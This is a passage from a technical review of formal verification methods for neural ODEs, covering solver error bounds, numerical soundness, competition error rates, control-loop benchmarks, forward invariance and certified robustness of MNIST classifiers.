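and then applies the usual linear bound for ReLU.

The experiments on MNIST used classifiers with two convolutions and one neural ODE. The table gives percentages on the first 1,000 test images, averaged over three training runs. An attack or proof at 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

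| Training | Correct on clean images | Withstood attack at 0.1 | Proved at 0.1 | Proved at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On attacked images | 99.2 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GAINS, for changes up to 0.11 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 0.2 |
| GAINS, for changes up to 0.22 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 79.7 |

The models in the second row withstood the attack on 95.4% of images, yet GAINS proved nothing about them. GAINS needs models trained with its own bounds in the loss, so it is more a way to build verifiable models than a tool for checking existing ones. This training reduced accuracy more on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Ordinary training reached 88.6% accuracy, while the GAINS model with the most proofs at 0.1 was correct on 75.1% of clean images and had a proof for 62.5%.

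GAINS also works on time series. On hospital records from the PhysioNet dataset, the model had to predict a patient's last measurements without seeing the preceding 24 hours. For 68.0% of the records, GAINS proved that perturbations of up to 0.1 could not raise the error above 1.1 times the normal error plus 0.01. The model's average error was 0.515, compared with 0.512 after ordinary training.

In a further experiment, an attack that tried only to change the solver's sequence of steps succeeded on 98.9% of images for ordinary models at 0.1, and on 65% to 73% for models trained with GAINS. A verifier that unrolled only the steps recorded for the original image would therefore miss some of the permitted inputs around most images.

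A GAINS proof covers one model run with one solver at a specific tolerance and first step size. A user who later tightens the tolerance to get more accurate solutions has to verify the model again.

### The gap between the flow and one Euler step

Bounding the solver's error allows a proof to move from the flow to the solver or back. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, did this for the simplest solver, a single Euler step of length 1. Its output u + f(u) is that of a residual network with one block. The error to bound is

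ε(u) = Φ(1, u) − (u + f(u))

Along a trajectory, the first derivative of x is f(x), and by the chain rule the second derivative is f′(x)f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian matrix of f. Integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ (1 − s) x″(s) ds = −x′(0) + ∫₀¹ x′(s) ds = −f(u) + Φ(1, u) − u

The right-hand side is exactly ε(u), so

ε(u) = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) f′(x(s)) f(x(s)) ds

The weights 1 − s integrate to ½ over the interval, so the error is a weighted average of the vectors ½f′(x)f(x) at the states the trajectory passes through. A verifier can compute a tube for times 0 to 1, then find a closed convex set Ω_ε that contains ½f′(x)f(x) for every x in the tube. An average of points in such a set stays in the set, so Ω_ε contains ε(u) for every input.

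Sayed and colleagues derive their bound slightly differently, using the Lagrange form of the remainder, in which ε(u) equals ½f′(x)f(x) at one unknown time t\*. This form is correct for a single variable but can fail for vectors. In the circle equation, f′(x)f(x) = −x, so ½f′(x)f(x) has length ½ everywhere on the unit circle. Starting from (1, 0), the exact flow reaches (0.540, 0.841) and the Euler step reaches (1, 1). The error is (−0.460, −0.159), which has length 0.486, so it does not equal ½f′(x)f(x) at any single time. The first coordinate would need t\* = 0.40 and the second t\* = 0.32.

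In the example, the vectors ½f′(x)f(x) form an arc and the true error lies beside it, so an Ω_ε that followed the arc closely could miss the error. In their experiment, Sayed and colleagues compute a small zonotope for each of 20 pieces of the tube and then put a box around all of them. Because the box is convex, their final bound is valid even though the argument with a single t\* is not.

### Moving a proof in either direction

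Once Ω_ε is known, an enclosure for one model gives an enclosure for the other:

- The flow's reachable set lies in Ω_ResNet + Ω_ε.
- The residual network's output set lies in Ω_ODE + (−Ω_ε).

Here Ω_ResNet and Ω_ODE are enclosures of the two models' outputs, and the plus sign is the Minkowski sum. The second rule adds the mirror image of the error set. Shrinking Ω_ODE by the error set would be wrong, because the error can push an output either way.

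Sayed and colleagues tried both directions on the five-variable fixed-point attractor, with a larger input box than in the TNODEV experiments. The safe set limited the first two variables to [0.2, 0.6] × [0.3, 0.85], and both proofs succeeded. Some simulated outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the enclosure for the residual network, so a proof that ignored the error would not have covered those outputs.

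The error bound was at most 0.064 in every coordinate. For comparison, Sayed and colleagues adapted an earlier result by Sander, Ablin and Peyré, which multiplies the largest error by (e^L − 1)/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant of f. For the attractor, L is 3.62, so the factor is about 10 and the bound becomes 0.64 in every coordinate. The resulting box has about 16 million times the volume of the box from the new bound, and neither proof succeeds with it.

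Some of that difference comes from using a single step. The factor (e^L − 1)/L also appears in the classical error bound for Euler's method, where it accounts for early errors that grow during later steps. With one step there are no later steps, so the integral above doesn't need the factor. For N equal steps, the classical bound on the attractor is about 0.64/N, or 0.0064 for a hundred steps, so the older kind of bound is still useful for solvers that take many steps, as the solvers in most deployed neural ODEs do.

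Both directions of the method still require a tube for the neural ODE, because Ω_ε depends on it. That tube already contains an enclosure of the flow at time 1, which a user who wants a proof about the flow could check directly. Going through the residual network helps only if its enclosure plus the error set is tighter. The opposite direction is more clearly useful, because it extends a proof about the neural ODE to the discrete network that a device might run.

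### Numerical errors inside the verifier

TIRA neglects the Runge–Kutta error when it solves the doubled system, so its bounds can exclude reachable states. For dx/dt = x with inputs in [1, 1.1] and T = 1, the doubled system consists of two copies of the equation, and the exact upper bound is 1.1e, or about 2.99011. Ten Euler steps give an upper bound of 2.853, which excludes states the model reaches. Ten steps of the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method come much closer but are still too low by 0.0000023.

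An error of that size changes a verdict only if the computed box barely fits inside the safe set. In many nonlinear examples, mixed monotonicity overestimates the reachable set by far more than this error, which gives some practical protection. That protection isn't guaranteed, and there is none where the method is exact, as it is here.

Validated integrators such as CAPD close this gap. They compute with intervals, round lower ends down and upper ends up, and add a bound on the error of each time step. They could also solve the doubled system. That system starts from a single point, so the integrator's enclosures would begin with zero width and tend to grow less than if they started from the whole input box. The verifier would then use the lower end of the enclosure for each lower bound and the upper end for each upper bound.

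For linear neural ODEs, a program has to cut off the series for the matrix exponential, but the missing terms are easy to bound. If the norm of At is 0.1 and the program stops after the fourth power, the rest of the series has a norm of less than 10⁻⁷, and a verifier can add a set of that size to the result. Rounding in the matrix products is a separate error. The seven steps of CORA's method for nonlinear ODEs include a margin for linearisation error but none for rounding. NNV's direct method combines simulated trajectories, so its result is exact only if the simulations are exact.

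Star sets add linear programs to the list. A linear programming solver normally stops within a tolerance, often around 10⁻⁶, and the maximum it reports can be slightly too small. A short calculation repairs this. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on cᵀα over all coefficients with Pα ≤ q, and every αᵢ lies between −1 and 1. Take any vector z with no negative entries and let r = c − Pᵀz. Then

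cᵀα = zᵀPα + rᵀα ≤ zᵀq + |r₁| + … + |rₘ|

The inequality holds for every such z, including one that a solver has computed only approximately. A good z makes r tiny and the bound tight. The verifier has to round carefully only when it evaluates this inequality, so the solver does not need to change.

### Wrong verdicts in competitions

The yearly competition for neural network verifiers gives some idea of how often tools are wrong, although it covers ordinary networks, not neural ODEs. Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), a correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In the main track, SobolBox had 55 incorrect results, NeuralSAT had 5 and CORA had 2, while the other four tools, including NNV, had none. CORA solved 1,872 problems correctly, so its error rate was about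 one in a thousand. Incorrect results also include claimed violations without a counterexample, so CORA's two may not be false proofs.

These numbers are probably too low. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the organisers mark a proof as wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof counts as correct if no tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark avoids this by translating 100 logic formulas with known answers, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks.

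In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another, because the hardware rounded differently. They therefore rescored the competition, accepting counterexamples that came within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. The number of accepted proofs fell from 926 to 908 for CORA, from 747 to 728 for NNV and from 1,122 to 740 for SobolBox, presumably because borderline counterexamples from other tools now contradicted them. Some of the rejected proofs may have been correct, since a property can hold with almost no margin.

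A tool can round rigorously and still be competitive. PyRAT's developers say its bounds account for floating-point error, and it came third of seven with no incorrect results. But careful rounding in the verifier doesn't determine which computer will run the model. If two computers return different outputs for the same input, a proof covers both only if its margin is larger than the difference between those outputs.

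## What has been proved about neural ODEs in control loops?

Most sound proofs about neural ODEs in control loops concern two benchmarks. In cartpole the controller is a neural ODE, and in adaptive cruise control the plant is one. For both, verifiers have proved safety over a limited time from a limited set of starting states. Forward invariance methods instead aim to prove that the state never leaves a given set, however long the system runs.

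### Cartpole

The cart moves along a frictionless track. Its position s, its velocity v, the angle θ of the pole it balances and the pole's angular velocity ω follow

ds/dt = v, dv/dt = a_cart, dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = a_pole

Both accelerations come from textbook mechanics and depend on θ, ω and the horizontal force F on the cart. The controller has eight hidden states h = (h₁, …, h₈), which follow

dh/dt = −h + tanh(W_rec h + W_in p + b), with p = (s, v, θ, ω)

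and it applies the force F = 10 tanh(W_out h), in newtons. The force depends on h and not directly on p, so the controller has a memory. Two carts in the same physical state can receive different forces if their controllers have different histories.

Sayed and colleagues took a starting state in which every variable is zero except the angle, which is 0.001. The input set contains all states within 0.0001 of it in each of the twelve coordinates. At the final time, the state has to lie in these ranges:

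| Variable | Safe range |
|---|---|
| Cart position | −0.015 to 0.015 |
| Cart velocity | −0.110 to 0.060 |
| Pole angle | −0.015 to 0.020 |
| Angular velocity | −0.050 to 0.160 |
| Each hidden state | −0.2 to 0.2 |

TNODEV proved this property, but it is a very small claim. If the angle is in radians, as is usual, the pole starts between 0.052 and 0.063 degrees from vertical, so the input set excludes a perfectly upright pole. The hidden states start near zero, so the proof covers only a controller that has just been switched on. Covering just the four physical ranges in the table would take about 23 billion boxes the size of the input set. The paper doesn't state the final time for this benchmark, so it is unclear how long the controller has to keep the pole up. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used the same margin of 0.0001 for cartpole and went up to two seconds.

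Proofs about controllers that aren't neural ODEs can also be limited to tiny input sets. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, used CORA on a small drone modelled on a gliding seed, with an ordinary ReLU network as its controller. The network has layers of only six, four and one neurons, but the aerodynamic equations are complicated. CORA couldn't handle the full equations, so Kessler and colleagues simplified them. They then proved that one of their two controllers brings the drone close to its target path within 20 seconds. The proof allows a range of starting heights but fixes the other five variables at single values, because ranges in several variables made the enclosures grow uncontrollably. Even so, some of the computations took more than eight hours.

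### Cruise control

The second benchmark has two cars, a lead car and the "ego" car that follows it. For each car,

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = γ

where x is position, v is speed and γ is acceleration. A learned network supplies the derivatives of the other four variables:

d/dt (γ_lead, γ_ego, a_ego, a_lead) = f_nn(γ_lead, γ_ego, a_ego, a_lead)

The variables a_ego and a_lead are the acceleration commands. In the linear version of the plant, f_nn has no activation function, while in the nonlinear version it uses tanh. The controller is an ordinary network with five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons each.

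The ego car tries to hold 30 metres per second while the lead car suddenly brakes at 2 metres per second squared. For five seconds, the distance between them has to satisfy

x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego

At 30 metres per second, the required distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 metres. Sayed and colleagues let the lead car start between 90 and 110 metres, at 31 to 33 metres per second, and the ego car between 10 and 11 metres, at 29 to 31 metres per second. These speed ranges are wider than in the original benchmark, where a single reachability call was enough for a proof.

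This input set is far larger than the one for cartpole, but the property is easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the cars start 79 metres apart, the smallest distance in the set, and both travel at 31 metres per second. If the lead car brakes at exactly 2 metres per second squared and the ego car holds its speed, the distance after t seconds is 79 − t² metres. After five seconds it is 54 metres, 0.6 more than the 53.4 required at this speed, so a controller that ignored the lead car would still pass. After six seconds the distance would be 43 metres, and the same controller would fail. The five-second proof rules out a controller that accelerates towards the lead car, but it isn't evidence that this one brakes in time.

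### What the proofs cost

The table gives TNODEV's results for the three rules it can use to split the input set.

| System | Rule | Time | Iterations | Proved cells | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Naive | 2.73 min | 2,037 | 1,019 | SAFE |
| Cartpole | MSIR | 56.43 s | 63 | 32 | SAFE |
| Cartpole | ING | 54.03 min | 5,000 | 0 | UNKNOWN |
| Cruise control, linear | Naive | 4.78 min | 15 | 8 | SAFE |
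| Cruise control, linear | MSIR | 2.72 min | 7 | 4 | SAFE |
| Cruise control, linear | ING | 120 min | 1,087 | 0 | UNKNOWN |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | Naive | 20.03 min | 41 | 21 | SAFE |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | MSIR | 29.61 min | 37 | 19 | SAFE |
| Cruise control, nonlinear | ING | 120 min | 607 | 0 | UNKNOWN |

On cartpole, the naive rule produced 1,019 cells, just under 2¹⁰. The input set's twelve sides are equally long, so the rule probably cut ten different sides of nearly every cell. MSIR produced only 32 cells, the number five well-chosen cuts would give. The running time fell by a factor of 2.9, much less than the number of cells did. This may be because TNODEV processes cells in parallel, and a long queue keeps more processors busy. That may also explain why MSIR took almost ten minutes longer than the naive rule on the nonlinear cruise control, despite making fewer calls.

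ING proved no cells on any of the three systems. Sayed and colleagues attribute this largely to the extra reachability calls that ING makes before each cut. But on cartpole, ING reached its iteration limit, which doesn't count those calls, so poor cuts must be the main cause there. Poor cuts also look like the bigger problem on cruise control, since the naive rule finished the linear version after only 15 iterations.

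In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had already verified the cruise control with three different plants and the same controller:

| Plant | Time |
|---|---|
| Linear neural ODE | 0.86 s |
| Original equations | 14.9 s |
| Nonlinear neural ODE | 998.7 s |

All three versions were safe. These times aren't directly comparable with TNODEV's because the speed ranges and computers were different. The plants may also have been different, since the 2022 paper lists the nonlinear network as ten tanh neurons followed by four tanh outputs, while the 2026 paper applies tanh only in the hidden layer. Still, the gap on the linear plant is large, 0.86 seconds against 2.72 minutes. NNVODE could use its exact direct method on that plant, while TNODEV used mixed monotonicity.

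In the 2022 table, replacing the original equations with a tanh network made the proof 67 times slower. An engineer who has usable equations for the plant therefore has good reason to verify those rather than a nonlinear network trained to imitate them.

### From the learned plant to the vehicle

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues trained their plant models on simulation data. They found the reachable sets of the three plants "largely similar", but they didn't bound the difference between a learned plant and the original. The missing bound matters little in this benchmark, because they also verified the original equations. A real car has no exact equations to verify, so a proof about the learned plant applies to the car only with a bound on the model's error.

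Small errors in the model could reduce the safety margin by metres. Suppose the model can be wrong about each car's acceleration by up to δ at every moment. Ignoring how the controller would react, each car's position after five seconds can be off by ½ × δ × 5² = 12.5δ, so the distance between them can be off by 25δ. The ego car's speed can be off by 5δ, which changes the required distance by 7δ. These add up to 32δ, so an error of 0.1 metres per second squared could reduce the safety margin by 3.2 metres.

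Given a bound, a verifier can build it into the equation. It replaces dx/dt = f(x) with

dx/dt = f(x) + e(t), where e(t) can be any value in a set E

and encloses the trajectories for every possible e. CORA's method for nonlinear ODEs treats its own linearisation error in this way. A SAFE verdict then covers every plant whose derivative stays within E of the learned one throughout the enclosure.

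Getting the bound in the first place is harder. Measurements give the error only at the measured states. If every relevant state is within a distance r of a measured one, the error is at most the largest measured error plus (L₁ + L₂)r, where L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants of the learned plant and the real one. The engineer can compute L₁ from the weights, but has to assume a value of L₂ for the car and justify it by physics or testing. The bound between a neural ODE and a residual network in the previous section didn't need such an assumption, because both models were known exactly.

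### Sets the state never leaves

The proofs above also cover only a finite time. If the set reached at time T lay inside the set of starting states, the same proof could be repeated to cover all later times. TNODEV's cartpole result doesn't allow this, because it shows only that the final states are somewhere in the safe set, which is at least 150 times as wide as the set of starting states in every coordinate.

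A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. A trajectory can only leave through the boundary, so we can prove invariance without solving the differential equation, by checking that the flow at the boundary never points outwards. This is the idea behind Nagumo's 1942 theorem.

The circle equation dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ shows how much easier this can be. Let V = x₁² + x₂². Then

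dV/dt = 2x₁(−x₂) + 2x₂x₁ = 0

so the distance from the origin never changes, and every disc around the origin is forward invariant. That one line covers all future times, while mixed monotonicity widens its box about 535-fold in a single turn. The set has to suit the flow, however. The square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] isn't forward invariant, because at the point (1, −0.5) the value of x₁ is rising.

Whatever the cartpole controller's weights are, its hidden states stay between −1 and 1 if they start there, so this range is a forward invariant set for them. When a hidden state hᵢ equals 1, its derivative is −1 plus a tanh, which is always negative. When hᵢ equals −1, the derivative is always positive. Finding a forward invariant set that also covers the cart and pole is the hard part.

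### FI-ODE

In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained a controller and a forward invariant set together. Their system is a segway described by its tilt, its speed and the rate at which the tilt changes. The controller is an ordinary three-layer network that maps the current state to a command. They count the whole loop as a neural ODE because the right-hand side of its equation contains a network.

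The set is an ellipsoid, S = { x : V(x) ≤ 0.15 } with V(x) = xᵀPx, and training adjusts the matrix P along with the controller. The training loss penalises states where V isn't falling fast enough. Sampling concentrates on states near the boundary of S, since that is where the proof needs the condition to hold. The proof then has three steps:

1. Lay a grid over the state space and keep the points near the boundary, so that small boxes around them cover all of it.
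2. Use the network verifier CROWN to compute an upper bound on dV/dt in each box.
3. If all these bounds are negative, S is forward invariant.

For a robust proof, step 2 also lets each of the eleven physical constants in the segway's equations vary by up to 2% in either direction. The proof then covers errors of that size in the constants, but only if the real segway follows equations of the same form.

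Huang and colleagues compared seven controllers. They tested each from 1,000 starting states in S chosen to provoke failures, first with the normal constants and then with the worst ones they could find. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that stayed in the set.

| Controller | Normal constants | Worst constants | Proof, normal | Proof, ±2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust LQR (linear) | 96.2 | 92.8 | no | no |
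| Robust MBP (network) | 94.3 | 93.6 | no | no |
| Standard training | 58.0 | 50.4 | no | no |
| Basic Lyapunov training | 90.2 | 52.6 | no | no |
| With sampling near the boundary | 100 | 68.9 | yes | no |
| With adversarial training | 100 | 97.8 | yes | no |
| With both | 100 | 100 | yes | yes |

Of the fourteen cases, the ones with a proof are exactly the ones where the search found no failure. The missing proofs are therefore due to real weaknesses in the controllers, not looseness in the verifier. This is unusually good for an incomplete method, probably largely because there are few variables.

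The proof for normal constants took 3.1 seconds and the robust one took 3,285 seconds, or about 55 minutes. More variables would be a serious problem because the number of grid points would grow much faster as the spacing shrinks. The boundary of a three-dimensional set is a surface, so halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by about four. For a twelve-variable system like cartpole, the same halving would multiply it by about 2,000. Huang and colleagues list higher dimensions as future work.

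The proof also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. A controller that updates only every 0.1 seconds, like the one in the cruise control benchmark, can keep applying an outdated command while the state crosses the boundary. Covering that case requires either a safety margin inside the boundary or a reachability computation for each control period.

### Changing the weights while the model runs

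Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, don't verify a finished model. They correct it as it runs, with a method they call invariance propagation. The user writes the requirement as h(x) ≥ 0, and the method keeps the inequality

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

true at every moment, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

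At each time step, the method solves a small optimisation problem to find the weights closest to the trained ones that satisfy the inequality. For the one-variable model dx/dt = w, with a trained weight w = −1, the requirement x ≥ 0 and α(h) = 2h, the inequality becomes w ≥ −2x. At x = 1 the lower bound is −2, so the weight stays at −1. At x = 0.25 the bound is −0.5, so the method raises the weight to −0.5. Once x falls to 0.5, it decays in proportion to e^(−2t) and never reaches zero.

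The inequality is linear in the weights of a linear output layer, so the problem is a quadratic program that can be solved quickly. It isn't linear in the weights of hidden layers, so Xiao and colleagues let those weights change over time according to an auxiliary linear equation and optimise that equation's input instead. In both cases, the computing time per step grows with the cube of the number of variables.

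On a spiral model that had to avoid certain regions, correcting 6 to 100 output weights made the model about two to eight times slower, and correcting the same numbers of hidden weights made it about eight to nineteen times slower. In a simulated driving task, a car had to overtake another using noisy lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. Over 100 test cases, the safety score, which has to be at least zero, was −17.26 for the plain neural ODE and 1.83 with the corrections. A conventional safety filter scored 24.60, but it kept the car much further from the other vehicle than necessary.

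Two further tests used models that predict how simulated robots move, with 34 limits taken from the range of the training data. The corrected models stayed within all the limits and were at least as accurate as the uncorrected ones. The limits apply to the models' predictions, so the result doesn't show that a robot would stay within them.

The theorem of Xiao and colleagues requires the inequality to hold at every moment, but their algorithm enforces it only when it solves the quadratic program. The theorem therefore doesn't establish their claim that the guarantee also holds between time steps. Suppose a state has to stay inside the unit disc and is at (1, 0), moving straight up at speed 1. At that instant h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² isn't falling, so the inequality holds. One Euler step of 0.1 takes the state to (1, 0.1), which is 1.005 from the origin and outside the disc. A strict guarantee for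 the running program would need a bound on how far the state can drift during a step.

The method also needs smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU, and Xiao and colleagues found that it suffers from vanishing gradients in deeper networks. It complicates later verification too, because it makes the weights depend on the state. A reachability tool that analyses only the trained weights therefore analyses a different model from the one that runs.

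## What has been proved about neural ODE image classifiers?

NNV has proved that networks with a linear ODE block assign many MNIST images the same class even when every pixel changes by one or two grey levels out of 255. Proofs that let every pixel change by 25 grey levels or more have so far been for networks that researchers trained specifically to be verifiable.

### The MNIST classifiers

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built six MNIST classifiers, three with convolutions and three with only fully connected layers around the ODE. The small and medium convolutional networks became the benchmark for later work. They process an image as follows:

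1. A convolution turns the 28 × 28 pixels into feature maps of 26 × 26 numbers, four maps in the small network and ten in the medium one. Batch normalisation and ReLU follow.
2. A second convolution shrinks the maps to 13 × 13, again followed by batch normalisation and ReLU.
3. The network flattens the maps into a single list of 676 numbers (small) or 1,690 numbers (medium).
4. This list is the starting state of a linear ODE, dx/dt = Ax + b.
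5. An output layer computes ten logits from the final state.

Because the ODE is linear, step 4 is an affine map x ↦ Mx + c, where M is a matrix exponential. The output layer is affine too, with weights W and biases d, so steps 4 and 5 combine into

logits = W(Mx + c) + d = (WM)x + (Wc + d)

An ordinary network with two convolutions and one fully connected layer could therefore compute exactly the same function.

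The block is also simpler than its size suggests. In the 2022 architecture, the ODE's right-hand side passes through a layer of only ten neurons, so A has rank at most 10. Every term of the exponential series except the first contains A, so M is the identity matrix plus a matrix of rank at most 10. If two lists of features differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the ten neurons, the block leaves that difference unchanged.

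### Two logits, two shapes

A box around the logits bounds each one separately and omits how they vary together, as the two-class example in the first section showed. If the true class's logit ranges from 2 to 4 and its closest rival's from 1 to 3, the box includes a point where the rival's logit is higher by 1.

A star set with centre (3, 2), basis vector (1, 1) and −1 ≤ α ≤ 1 has the same two ranges but keeps the difference at exactly 1, which proves that the class can't change.

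A verifier that uses a box must show that the lowest value of the true logit exceeds the highest value of every rival. With a star, it can instead find the smallest value of the true logit minus each rival, which takes nine linear programs for ten digits. Comparing the logits directly matters in practice because all ten depend on the same features.

### NNV and TNODEV on 50 images

Sayed and colleagues compared NNV 2.0 and TNODEV on the first 50 MNIST test images, letting every pixel change by up to 0.5/255 of the brightness range. TNODEV can't yet process convolutions or other ordinary layers, so NNV computes the reachable sets for those layers in both pipelines. The pipelines differ only in the ODE block, where NNV keeps its star set and TNODEV uses boxes.

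TNODEV must first enclose the star set entering the block in a box, which it can do in two ways. The "LP-tight" mode solves linear programs to find the exact range of each coordinate. The "fast" mode ignores the linear constraints from the ReLU layers, which is quicker but can give wider ranges.

| Network | Method | Proved, out of 50 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.83 |
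| Small | TNODEV, LP-tight | 29 | 22.97 |
| Small | TNODEV, fast | 29 | 2.20 |
| Medium | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 |
| Medium | TNODEV, LP-tight | 30 | 35.87 |
| Medium | TNODEV, fast | 30 | 0.83 |

NNV verified 20 more images than TNODEV on each network. On the small network, it was about twice as fast as TNODEV's LP-tight mode, which spent longer solving linear programs than NNV spent on its whole computation. TNODEV's fast mode verified every image that LP-tight did, and was 5 times as fast as NNV on the small network and 200 times as fast on the medium one.

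The computation required for NNV's precision grows quickly with the size of the network. Its star sets need a basis vector for each of the 784 pixels and another for every ReLU neuron whose input could have either sign, and NNV has to propagate all of these vectors through the ODE block. At 166.4 seconds per image, NNV would take about 19 days to process the full test set of 10,000 images, compared with 2.3 hours for TNODEV's fast mode.

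The paper doesn't explain why the fast mode took longer on the small network than on the medium one, which has 2.5 times as many state variables. Start-up overhead in the first run could be the reason. The paper also describes 0.83 seconds as the time for the interval propagation, which may exclude the time NNV spent on the convolutions. If so, the 200-fold speedup is too high.

### Where the box loses the proof

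A two-variable example shows how a box around the output of a linear block can spoil a proof. Take

dx₁/dt = dx₂/dt = 0.549(x₁ + x₂)

for one unit of time, with both variables starting anywhere in [0, 1]. The flow triples the sum x₁ + x₂ and leaves the difference x₁ − x₂ unchanged. The final state is therefore y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂, and the smallest box around all final states is [0, 3] × [0, 3].

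Suppose the output layer gives the true class a lead of y₁ − y₂ + 2 over its rival. Since y₁ − y₂ equals x₁ − x₂, the lead is always between 1 and 3, and the classifier is robust. But the box does not record that y₁ and y₂ rise together. It includes the point (0, 3), where the lead would be −1, so the proof fails.

The MNIST networks have the same problem in hundreds of dimensions. Sayed and colleagues found that, on representative images, the total width of the box grew across the ODE block by a factor of 6.9 on the small network and 8.4 on the medium one. The boxes around the block's output are already the smallest possible, so a better interval method for the block alone wouldn't help.

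Sayed and colleagues conclude that the whole gap comes from the linear block, partly because the two modes proved the same number of images. The equal counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because both modes turn the incoming star set into a box, which discards the relations between the 676 or 1,690 features before the block begins. The comparison shows that tighter ranges for individual features didn't help, but it doesn't measure how much keeping those relations would have helped.

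A verifier could avoid the loss at the block's output and still use interval arithmetic by multiplying the matrices W and M in advance and bounding each lead directly from the features. In the example, bounding x₁ − x₂ + 2 over [0, 1] × [0, 1] gives the exact range, from 1 to 3. This bound is never looser than TNODEV's and takes little extra computation. Using it would also show how many of the 20 missing proofs are due to the second box and how many to the first.

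Mixed monotonicity, TNODEV's main method, did much worse on these networks. When all pixels could change, it verified no images within the time and iteration limits. It succeeded only when a single pixel could change, and then took about 26 minutes per image. The method adds the absolute values of all influences between variables, even where influences of opposite sign would cancel. If the off-diagonal entries of A had an average absolute value of 0.01, those in each row of the small network's matrix would add up to about 6.75, and the box could grow by a factor of e^6.75, or about 850, in one unit of time. Sayed and colleagues therefore used the exact matrix exponential for this benchmark.

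Neither tool split the input set in this comparison. Sayed and colleagues plan to make TNODEV split the image set, but halving the range of each of the 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, far too many to verify. Splitting can only work here if a few pixels account for most of the looseness.

### What half a grey level covers

MNIST stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A change of 0.5/255 is half a grey level, too small to reach another whole number, so the original is the only 8-bit image in the tested set. If an attacker can only submit ordinary image files, the proof shows nothing more than running the network once on the original image would.

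The proof covers the values between the grey levels. A camera measures brightness on a nearly continuous scale and then rounds it. Every measurement that rounds to a given stored image lies within half a level of it, so the proof guarantees that rounding didn't change the predicted class. It also covers fractional changes that software makes after loading the image, as long as no pixel moves by more than half a level.

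At one full grey level, the set contains up to 3⁷⁸⁴ 8-bit images, or about 10³⁷⁴. TNODEV verified only 1 of the 50 images at this size, on both networks and in both modes. Doubling the permitted change roughly doubles the boxes' widths, while the true class's lead on the original image stays the same. For nearly all the images that TNODEV had verified at half a level, that lead must have been too small to offset the wider boxes.

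### Larger changes with star sets

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested larger changes in 2022, on 50 randomly chosen images per test. The table gives the number of proofs for their three convolutional networks, with the average seconds per image in brackets. In the last column, only 80 pixels could change, but each by up to 25.5 grey levels.

| Network | 0.5 levels | 1 level | 2 levels | 25.5 levels, 80 pixels |
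|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (676 variables) | 49 (14.0) | 48 (15.8) | 43 (17.6) | 39 (4.5) |
| Medium (1,690 variables) | 50 (176.5) | 50 (193.8) | 50 (293.8) | 50 (182.0) |
| Large (2,704 variables) | 50 (1,064) | 50 (1,089) | 50 (1,736) | 50 (779.3) |

The three fully connected networks, whose ODE blocks have far fewer variables, were much faster to verify. NNVODE verified at least 48 of 50 images in every test, taking about half a second or less per image.

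The 2022 definition counts a network as robust on an image if all the altered copies receive the same label as the original, even if that label is wrong, so these numbers don't measure accuracy. The large network misclassifies about 4% of test images, so a sample of 50 should contain two errors on average, yet all 50 images count as robust in every test. The 2026 definition requires the original prediction to be correct, so the one image that NNV didn't prove robust on the small network in 2026 may be one that the network misclassifies.

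Sayed and colleagues, citing the 2022 paper, credit NNV with 49 of 50 proofs on the small network at one grey level. The 2022 table gives 0.96, or 48 of 50, at one grey level and 49 at half a level, so the figure of 49 probably comes from the wrong column. More importantly, the two papers used different samples of images, which makes the comparison at one grey level indirect. Even so, a different sample can't plausibly explain a gap between 1 proof and 48.

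The newer version of NNV doesn't update these results, because the benchmarks that Tumlin and colleagues added for NNV3 include no neural ODE classifiers.

### Training with the verifier's bounds

According to *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, later work found that much of the resistance to adversarial changes that neural ODE classifiers showed in earlier experiments disappears under stronger attacks. Several of those experiments had suggested that these classifiers resist such changes better than ordinary networks do. Most attacks follow the gradient of the network's loss, and adaptive solvers can make that gradient misleading, causing weak attacks to miss harmful changes. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every permitted change, including those an attack would miss.

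GAINS, the verifier from that paper, proved up to 89.0% of MNIST images robust to changes of 0.1 in every pixel, but only after the classifier was trained with GAINS's own bounds, as described earlier. A change of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, 51 times the change in the comparison between NNV and TNODEV. GAINS also works when the ODE block is nonlinear.

GAINS can prove robustness for far fewer images when the permitted change exceeds the one used in training. At 0.15, a network trained for changes of up to 0.11 withstood attacks on 84.0% of images, but GAINS could prove robustness for only 47.2%. For the 37% that withstood attack but had no proof, nobody knows whether the network is robust. A network trained for changes of up to 0.22 withstood attacks on 86.8% of images at 0.15, and GAINS proved robustness for 83.7%, but this network was less accurate on unaltered images. Developers therefore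 have to decide before training how large a change they want to prove robustness against.

### Classes as regions the state can't leave

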